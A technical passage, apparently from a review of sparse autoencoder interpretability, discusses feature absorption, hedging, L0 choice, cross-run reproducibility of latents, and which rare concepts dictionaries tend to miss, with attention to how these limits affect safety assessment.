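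Composition also reduces the number of active latents, but by joining independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, with two active on each object. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active on each object. If all nine combinations are equally common, the best single latent for "blue" in the larger dictionary has perfect precision but a recall of only one third.

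Leask and colleagues looked for composition in a real dictionary by training a second, smaller SAE on its decoder directions. The original dictionary, for GPT-2, had 49,152 latents. The second had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E and a few others. To check the decomposition, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so it is far from a complete account of the latents.

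A larger dictionary does not necessarily solve these problems, even though it has room for both general and specific latents. Leask and colleagues tested what the extra room is used for by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others duplicated existing latents, so they made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced those latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Most of the rest were variants or combinations of the smaller dictionary's latents.

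A larger dictionary can therefore add a missing concept and, in the same training run, split one that was intact. The objective sets no natural stopping point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that as a dictionary becomes extremely wide, the categories become finer until each separate direction in the data has its own latent. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand.

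### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary lacks room for two correlated features, a latent for one of them picks up part of the other. The reconstruction term causes this, and a stronger sparsity penalty often does not help.

The A and B example shows why. If the dictionary has only one latent and its direction is **a**, the reconstruction misses **b** on 2% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.02. The best single direction is **a** + 0.24**b**, which lowers the error to about 0.015. This latent is active on all cases of A, so its recall is perfect, but increasing its strength to steer the model would also add some of B. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one picks up a negative amount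 of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions had lost components along the new ones. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

An L0 that is too low has a similar effect even when the dictionary has enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated synthetic activations from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct.

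They then compared the SAE trained at L0 5 with a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents on average. The SAE, whose latents mix features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. At this limit, about six of the active features have no active latent, and a latent that includes parts of the features that usually occur with its own recovers some of what is missing. SAE designs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction against L0, and at low L0 the true dictionary would look worse on this plot than the wrong one.

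One method for finding a better L0 uses the decoder directions. In a clean dictionary, most latents are unrelated to a given activation, so the activation's projections onto their decoder directions should be near zero. Mixed latents produce larger projections because they contain pieces of many features. The tester takes a batch of activations, projects each one onto every decoder direction, and sorts all the values from highest to lowest. The score is the value whose position in this list is n times the batch size, where n is well above any plausible L0. Setting n to about half the number of latents worked well in language models. The tester repeats this for dictionaries trained at different L0 values and looks for the lowest score, or for the point just before the score jumps as L0 falls.

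In the synthetic data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it pointed to an L0 of roughly 200–250, about where sparse probes performed best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks. Most of the public dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse.

The agreement with the probes shows that the result extends beyond toy data, but the evidence comes from a few layers of two small models. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a dictionary at each L0. The score was sometimes nearly flat at high L0 values. There may also be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed.

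In the first-letter results, too, average F1 was highest at an L0 well below 200, about 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. Zhang and colleagues found that as L0 rose, the general latent was active on 41%, then 91%, then 99% of the special cases, but at the highest L0 it also responded to many unrelated inputs. Raising L0 can therefore reduce missed cases but add false alarms, and the best setting depends on the concept.

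### Matryoshka dictionaries and other replies

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The training objective sums the reconstruction errors at all five sizes.

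In the A and B example, suppose the smallest level contains only latent A. This level's squared error on B is 2 if latent A is inactive, because the level reconstructs nothing, and 1 if latent A is active. The specific latent cannot reduce this error because it belongs to a later level, so latent A has to be active on B too.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. It was also better at removing one concept from the activations without damaging others, and its scores on almost all measures held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Training took about 50% longer. Explained variance was slightly lower, at 70% compared with 72%, so someone choosing by that measure alone would have picked BatchTopK despite its much higher absorption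 rate.

Hedging is the less visible drawback. The inner levels are in effect small dictionaries, so in a level with only latent A, training would favour the direction **a** + 0.24**b**. Absorption subtracts some of the special case from the general latent's encoder, and hedging adds some. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes weighting the levels so that the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one inner level, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and two other measures over both the standard and the Matryoshka designs. One related measure improved with higher weights, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. They do not expect one set of weights to suit every latent.

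Other proposals keep a single level and change the training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns in which tokens occur together, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) adds a term that encourages the SAE to use latents consistently across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

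Even the Matryoshka result does not guarantee a low rate for a particular concept, because the rate of 0.05 is an average over the letters of the alphabet. A safety team whose concept has many special cases would still have to measure the general latent's recall on each of them.

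## What a histogram of maximum similarities shows

Computing a histogram of maximum similarities requires only the decoder directions of two dictionaries, whereas explained variance, loss recovered and L0 require running the dictionary on text. A tall bar near 1 is encouraging because it means that two training runs arrived at many of the same directions. But the histogram has one entry per latent, so it omits any concept for which neither dictionary has a latent.

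### What is compared with what

The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a direction d and a dictionary with decoder directions e₁ to eₘ,

maximum cosine similarity of d = the largest of cos(d, e₁), cos(d, e₂), …, cos(d, eₘ)

The average over many directions d is the mean maximum cosine similarity, often abbreviated MMCS.

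The use of maximum similarities for SAEs goes back to *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022). They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, built synthetic activations with about five active features each, and trained SAEs on them. For every true feature, they found the closest decoder direction. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered almost all the features, even when the dictionary had several times as many latents as features.

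In a language model the true features are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but has "only one way to be right", so agreement between two dictionaries should indicate that both are right. Their results on a small language model differed too much from those on synthetic data to support a firm conclusion.

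This step changed what the number measures. When a tester searches the dictionary for each true feature, a low maximum similarity means that the dictionary lacks that feature. If the tester instead searches the true features for a match to each latent, a low value means that the latent matches no feature, and features missing from the dictionary have no effect. Comparing two dictionaries does not involve the true features.

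Suppose a network has three features at right angles, f₁, f₂ and f₃. Dictionary A has latents with directions f₁, f₁ and f₂, and dictionary B has latents with directions f₁, f₂ and f₂, so both lack f₃.

| Comparison | Similarities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature with its closest latent in A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Each latent in A with its closest feature | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Each latent in A with its closest latent in B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
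| A and B, using each latent only once | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

The last row uses one-to-one matching. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, so the two copies of f₁ in A can no longer match the same direction in B. This reveals the duplicates but not the missing feature. If B had the same directions as A (f₁, f₁ and f₂), the one-to-one score would be 1 even though both dictionaries lacked f₃.

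The mean also depends on the direction of comparison. If one dictionary has f₁ and f₂ and a larger one has all three features, the mean is 1 when the smaller dictionary's features are matched to the larger's, and 0.67 when the larger's are matched to the smaller's.

Most language-model dictionaries have too few duplicates for the matching method to matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched essentially the same share of latents with either method. Some dictionaries have more duplicates. In one set for the vision model DINOv2, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports about 350 duplicated latents for one design and fewer than 30 for each of four others.

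Papers report different stability statistics. *Aligned Training* gives a one-way mean, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives a mean, the share of latents above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder directions to match. A "stability" of 0.8 that is a mean therefore can't be compared with one of 80% that is a share of latents.

### The two peaks

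The forum post *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023) examines the shape of the histogram using six SAEs with between 256 and 8,192 latents, trained from different random starts on 128-dimensional activations from a small language model. When the 1,024-latent dictionary was scored against the 8,192-latent one, the histogram had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3.

The post speculates that the latents near 1 are the "real" ones and that those near 0.3 are dead or reflect noise. Latents that scored high against one larger dictionary usually scored high against another too. Below 0.5, the histogram closely matched one made from random vectors. The test was fairly sensitive, since it could distinguish random dictionaries of 8,192 entries from random ones of 16,384.

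The share of high-similarity latents fell from over 90% in the 256-latent dictionary to under 25% in the 4,096-latent one. Their number still rose, so the larger dictionaries had more reproducible latents as well as many more unmatched ones. The comparison always took each latent in the smaller dictionary and found its closest match in the larger. When the smaller dictionary had 1,024 latents and the larger had 8,192, at least 7,168 latents in the larger one were not the closest match of any latent in the smaller, and the histogram omits them.

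### Where chance puts the lower peak

The number of dimensions and the size of the dictionary determine the position of the lower peak. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.088 in 128 dimensions. For large n, its distribution is close to normal.

The best of 8,192 random matches should lie roughly where a single match has a 1 in 8,192 chance of scoring higher. For a normal distribution, this point is 3.67 standard deviations above the mean:

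3.67 × 0.088 ≈ 0.32

This agrees with the observed peak. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which also uses 128 dimensions, describes a mean similarity of 0.73 as 2.44 times the random level, which puts that level at 0.30.

Chance similarity is much lower in larger models. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, the same calculation gives 4.2 × 0.021, or about 0.09. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore at chance level in the small model but far above it in Gemma. The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. If they are concentrated in fewer dimensions, chance similarity is higher, and a random dictionary concentrated in the same way would be a better baseline.

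*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) recommends reporting every stability score next to its random baseline. In short training runs, it found decoder similarity within 1.5% of that baseline even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. In Liu's experiment, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass over the data, but similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

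### How many latents recur

The usual way to test reproducibility is to train two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this for Pythia-160M, a small open model, using SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if one-to-one matching gave it the same partner by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a dictionary of Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

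Adding more runs to the comparison only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was smaller in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents per token, and it grew with longer training.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents and trained on another layer of the same model, reached a mean one-to-one similarity of about 0.80. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because the dictionaries were half the size, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, and a mean of 0.80 can include many poor matches. In their comparison of two TopK runs,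 about 2,700 of the 16,384 matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58.

Those matches also depended on how often a latent was active. The rarest latents, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. A latent for a rare safety concept could easily be among the rarest, so the overall mean would be a poor guide to whether it recurs.

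In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent in one run had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The share of these rarely recurring latents fell at first with more training data, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

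The studies disagree about which design is most reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that almost all latents recurred in ReLU SAEs with a strength penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found these SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues ranked TopK higher. Their ReLU dictionaries had a large tail of rarely active latents with poor matches, so differences in how each group trained its SAEs and handled nearly dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

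The result also depends on the 0.7 threshold. In Ghosh and colleagues' smallest BatchTopK run, only 2% of latents met the strict criterion, but the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner for 67% of latents, and the average decoder similarity was 0.45, well above chance. Such partners do not necessarily represent the same concept. In one moderately similar pair from their ReLU dictionaries, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

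### Does recurrence show that a latent is real?

Some theory supports the idea that agreement between dictionaries indicates truth. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about dictionaries that use exactly k active latents per input. Two such dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their latents, if both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations and neither can produce the same activation from two different sets of latent strengths. With 16 latents and three active, the theorem requires about 940,000 suitably chosen activations, though SAEs in a synthetic test with the same settings did well with 50,000. More importantly, the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, which no SAE of a language model achieves.

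As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of latents recurred in nearly every run than with the trained model. Many latents from the random model still received descriptions that predicted their activity well. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned than a plausible description is.

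But runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the model. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examines a design that builds decoder directions from real activations and was considered stable. The runs used to show this stability had started from the same decoder, so the distance between them was zero before training began. With independent random starts, the design converged about half as fast as an ordinary TopK SAE. One can detect this problem by plotting the distance between runs over training and checking whether it starts high.

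The same caution applies to public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same random seed, which may inflate matches between them. In two of the three example pairs in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the matched latents have the same position number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely among more than 16,000 latents if the initializations were independent, so those runs probably shared an initialization too.

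Independent runs can also produce the same error, because they minimise the same objective on the same data. In the earlier example, a concept A and its special case B have feature directions **a** and **b**. If two runs both learn the absorbing code, their latents match perfectly, although one latent in each run has the direction **a** + **b**, which is not a feature. This error could go undetected even in a comparison with the true features, because the cosine similarity of **a** + **b** with **b** is 0.71, just above the usual threshold.

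Features that both dictionaries miss are even harder to detect. If a network has 800 features and two dictionaries both learn exactly the 80 most common, their similarity is 1, but each recovers only 10% of the features. This is an extreme case, but SAEs favour frequent features, so independent runs are likely to omit many of the same rare ones.

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 features. The mean similarity was 0.60 between runs and 0.75 between latents and true features. Their score matches items one-to-one, so the smaller set limits the number of pairs. Here there are 80 pairs, and the 0.75 leaves out 720 of the 800 features. Song and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee completeness. When they instead used 160 latents for 80 features, the similarity to true features rose to 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because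 each run filled its spare latents differently.

### Is a latent without a match noise?

The match with random vectors in the 2023 post is weaker evidence than it looks, because any direction unrelated to the other dictionary would score near the random level, even that of a real feature the other dictionary lacks. The post lists this possibility but does not rule it out.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) took the 657 GPT-2 latents that had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary and added them to it. When added one at a time, 628 of them reduced the reconstruction error, and adding all 657 reduced it by almost 10%, so it would be a mistake to call them noise.

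Unmatched latents also occur between dictionaries of equal size. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. An auditor with only the second dictionary might never have found the pattern. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs were easier to describe.

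Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, those that rarely recur, matter less on average. Deleting them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than deleting stable latents, even when four times as many were deleted. The few latents that jointly rebuild the dominant direction of variance are an exception, because they seldom recur but matter a great deal. The descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable latents more often corresponded to phrases or grammatical roles. These results are averages over ordinary text, so they cannot show that a particular unstable latent is unimportant for safety.

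They attribute much of the instability to several features sharing a region with few dimensions. Any two different axes can describe a plane, and training does little to favor one pair over another. To test this, they generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different starting points nearly always recovered the other 80. They also consistently found the plane itself, but directions within it recurred only about a quarter of the time.

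In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs likewise occupied much the same region, which had an effective dimension of about 60–65% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable latents. The region is reproducible but still has hundreds of dimensions, so knowing it would not help much in finding the direction for one concept. The researchers also caution that shared regions may not account for every unstable latent.

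### A matching direction does not fix when the latent fires

A histogram of decoder similarities doesn't account for the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. Suppose two JumpReLU dictionaries each have a latent with the same decoder direction, but one latent has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 3. On an input where both pre-activations are 2, only the first latent is active. Their similarity is still 1, but a monitor built on the second would miss that input. Absorption can also cause a latent with the right decoder direction to stay inactive on some inputs where its feature is present.

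*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows more generally that two SAEs with the same dictionary can give their latents very different strengths on the same data. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes from theory that even perfect reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct strengths. Requiring the encoder directions to match, as Paulo and Belrose do, reduces these differences, but a latent's activity still depends on its threshold and, in a TopK design, on how strongly other latents respond. Finding out whether two latents detect the same cases requires running both on the same inputs and comparing when they are active.

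## Which concepts a dictionary tends to drop

Dictionaries mostly drop rare concepts, and there is a rough rule for how rare a concept must be before it is likely to be missing. Some common concepts also lack a usable latent, either because of their geometry or because they nearly always occur with something else. An assessor can use these patterns to decide which concepts to test first.

### Frequent features come first

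The evidence is clearest in synthetic data, where researchers know every feature. Korznikov and colleagues tried two frequency distributions in their experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. One had a long tail of rare features, as language models do, and gave the low recovery rates reported earlier. In the other, every feature was equally common, appearing in 1 input in 160.

When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Rarity cannot explain this failure, because the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input makes it harder to reconstruct inputs well using wrong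 directions.

When feature frequencies had a long tail, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other designs' fell to 7–9%. Matryoshka recovered a few more moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

The frequency distribution helps explain how an SAE can recover so few features and still explain 71% of the variance. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences in this data. If a dictionary recovered only those, the rarest of them would appear in about 1 in 35 inputs, so many of the missing features would not be especially rare.

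### Correlated and hierarchical features

Independent random features are a crude model of a neural network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses generated data with more realistic structure. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a specific feature ("golden retriever") can be present only if its parent ("dog") is, and features with the same parent cannot be present at once. Other features tend to occur together.

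In this data, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about this much. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about 0.35, so the overlap in the earlier experiment was probably more severe than in a real model.

The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of real dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs did best, detecting the feature closest to each latent with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The 0.88 overstates how well the SAE covers the features, because it averages over latents, and at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own and so aren't counted.

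*SynthSAEBench* also found that good reconstruction does not imply good latents. Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, had the best explained variance but poor latents. Matryoshka had good latents despite poor explained variance, but it was among the failures in the earlier experiment, so neither study gives a reliable ranking of designs. Both studies constructed every feature as a single direction, so more complicated geometry cannot be the only reason that SAEs miss features.

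### London boroughs and the frequency threshold

The best-known evidence from a real model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time. To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

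Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then took 100–200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared coverage with how often each word appeared in a proxy for the training data. Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were not dead:

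| Latents | Latents that were not dead | One divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains this pattern with a simple model in which training allocates a limited number of latents among features. A feature without a latent adds reconstruction error every time it occurs, and giving it a latent removes most of that error. If all features are single directions of equal strength, the best dictionary with N latents covers the N most frequent features. Word frequencies roughly follow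 Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is 1/n as frequent as the first. If feature frequencies do too, the cutoff frequency for coverage falls in proportion to 1/N, as Templeton and colleagues observed.

If the rule also holds for Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with 73,728 working latents has a cutoff near 1 token in 74,000. A concept that appears in 1 token in 100,000 would probably have no latent of its own. This is a large extrapolation from single words in one model, but it gives an assessor a first estimate before any testing.

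The rule has other limits. Word counts only roughly measure how often a concept occurs, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. A latent with a fitting description may still have poor recall. The reconstruction can also preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, as when latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The SAEs were trained on data similar to Claude's training data, so the results don't show whether a concept must be frequent in the model's training data or in the dictionary's.

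### What later work adds

Later studies mostly support the link with frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also predicts that larger dictionaries recover the most common features first and then progressively rarer ones. It further predicts that a general latent lost to feature splitting should return if the dictionary keeps growing with a suitable sparsity.

In synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, a feature's frequency was only weakly related to whether it recurred across runs when dictionaries had 80 or 160 latents, but the relation was clear at 1,000 and 10,000. In a small example from vision, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used labelled bird photographs to look for a latent matching "purple underparts". None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed a bird with purple underparts, which the paper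 attributes to the rarity of such birds in the data.

Making the dictionary larger is an inefficient way to capture missing concepts, partly because, as Leask and colleagues found, many of the extra latents go to concepts that are already covered. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also had earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest, so they did cover some new concepts.

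Larger dictionaries also need more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found something similar for reconstruction. Doubling the dictionary roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed before explained variance levelled off, and extra passes over the same activations did not make up for a lack of variety.

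Absorption does not seem to affect mainly rare concepts. *C²R* compared absorption rates with frequency for the 26 first-letter features in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1, and the rate rose only slightly with frequency, if at all. The comparison was meant to check that *C²R*'s extra training term did not neglect rare features, so ordinary dictionaries, trained without it, may behave differently. Still, an assessor should not assume that a common concept is safe from absorption.

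### Curved families of features

Some concepts vary continuously, and the network may represent their values along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold, and the circle of weekdays is an example. An SAE can approximate a circle with four latents, each covering a quarter of it, or more closely with 24 latents, each covering a shorter arc. In toy experiments by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs could use dozens of latents on a circle before the training loss stopped falling.

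These latents may displace latents for rarer features. Suppose a circular family is present on 1 token in 10, and another latent would reduce its error by 1%. This lowers the average error by 0.001, measured in units of one feature's full contribution. A latent for a feature on 1 token in 100,000 would lower it by at most 0.00001. Training therefore favours the extra latent on the circle, which reduces the average error at least 100 times as much.

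Whether a larger dictionary finds new features or adds latents to families it already covers depends on how quickly the benefit of further latents shrinks. Michaud and colleagues assume that the error on a family with n latents falls as n^−β, and that the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^−(1 + α). When β is smaller than α, the share of latents that find new features approaches zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, a single common family took most of the latents, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

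Nobody knows α or β for a language model, so it is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the toy data varied in strength as well as position on the manifold, extra latents stopped helping early. If real families are like that, the problem may be minor.

There is better evidence that real dictionaries divide such families among many latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those with explained variance above 0.85. For families such as days, years, colours and temperatures, they counted how many latents it took to reconstruct the family's shape. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, so no design used a compact group. For the family of years, most designs learned some latents that respond to the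 last digit, and so are active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

The concept is therefore still in the dictionary as a whole, but a tester who looks for a single latent will find only fragments with low recall. Grouping latents by decoder similarity failed to recover the full group. Grouping them by which latents tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked better. The second method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

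### Concepts that an encoder cannot separate

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, so it is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three equally common concepts lie along the same direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 2.5 isolates the strongest, but no threshold isolates the middle one. With a threshold of 1.5, the latent catches every case of the middle concept but also every case of the strongest, so its precision for the middle concept is 50% and its F1 is 0.67.

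*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded about 0.5 at any sparsity on a cluster that a line could not separate. A linear probe has the same kind of boundary and would fail on the same concept, so comparing a latent with a linear probe would not reveal the problem.

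TopK's boundaries are more flexible because its latents compete, but it uses the same number of latents for every input. In a second experiment, on five concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when K exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues propose a design called SpaDE, in which a latent's strength depends on the activation's distance from a learned point. SpaDE had an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster and the best latents for ten classes of images in DINOv2. But the tests involved concepts that exclude one another, and SpaDE can split a concept too finely, so it may do less well on ordinary text.

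A dictionary can also drop a concept that often occurs with another. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in a toy model that when concepts occur together often enough, an SAE can reduce its error by combining them into one latent, even if their directions are at right angles. For example, if nearly every harmful request in the training data is followed by a refusal, a dictionary might have one latent for the combination and none for a harmful request that the model is about to answer.

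### Remedies for rare features

Even a dictionary with enough latents for every feature may fail to learn the rare ones, because they produce few training updates. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. With plain gradient descent, a decoder direction's error shrinks at a rate proportional to how often its feature is present, so a feature on 1 input in 100,000 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as one on 1 input in 10. Adam, the optimiser that most SAE training uses, reduces this gap by rescaling the updates, but in an idealised calculation the rarer feature still takes at least 100 times as long.

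Their method, BeFOND, approximately divides this frequency factor out of each update. It also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation. If one latent already accounts for part of an activation, this calculation makes overlapping latents less active.

Vafaii and colleagues tested it on *SynthSAEBench* data with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. The table gives the average F1 for the rarest quarter of features. Some of the modifications are meant to keep latents from dying, such as redirecting dead latents towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly.

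| Design | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1 when modified | Dead latents when modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 | not needed | not needed |

The modifications produced large gains, which suggests that ordinary training wastes much of a dictionary's capacity for rare features, although the gains were measured in only one run per design. Matching Pursuit also did well here, but its latents were poor when the dictionary was four times too small, so the best design depends on the number of latents available.

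The rare features in this test are only mildly rare, however. The rarest are present in about 1 input in 2,000, so each appears about 100,000 times in 200 million training inputs. Many safety concepts are likely to be far rarer. A faster learning rule also does not change which features are worth a latent when there are too few latents for all of them.

With 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, single BeFOND latents averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 classification tasks, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka trained on the same amount of data. BeFOND was also better at changing one attribute of a represented entity without affecting others. These tasks were not chosen to test rare features, so the results do not show that BeFOND's advantage on rare features carries over to language models. BeFOND also takes more compute to run because of its repeated calculation.

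### Rare safety concepts and the choice of data

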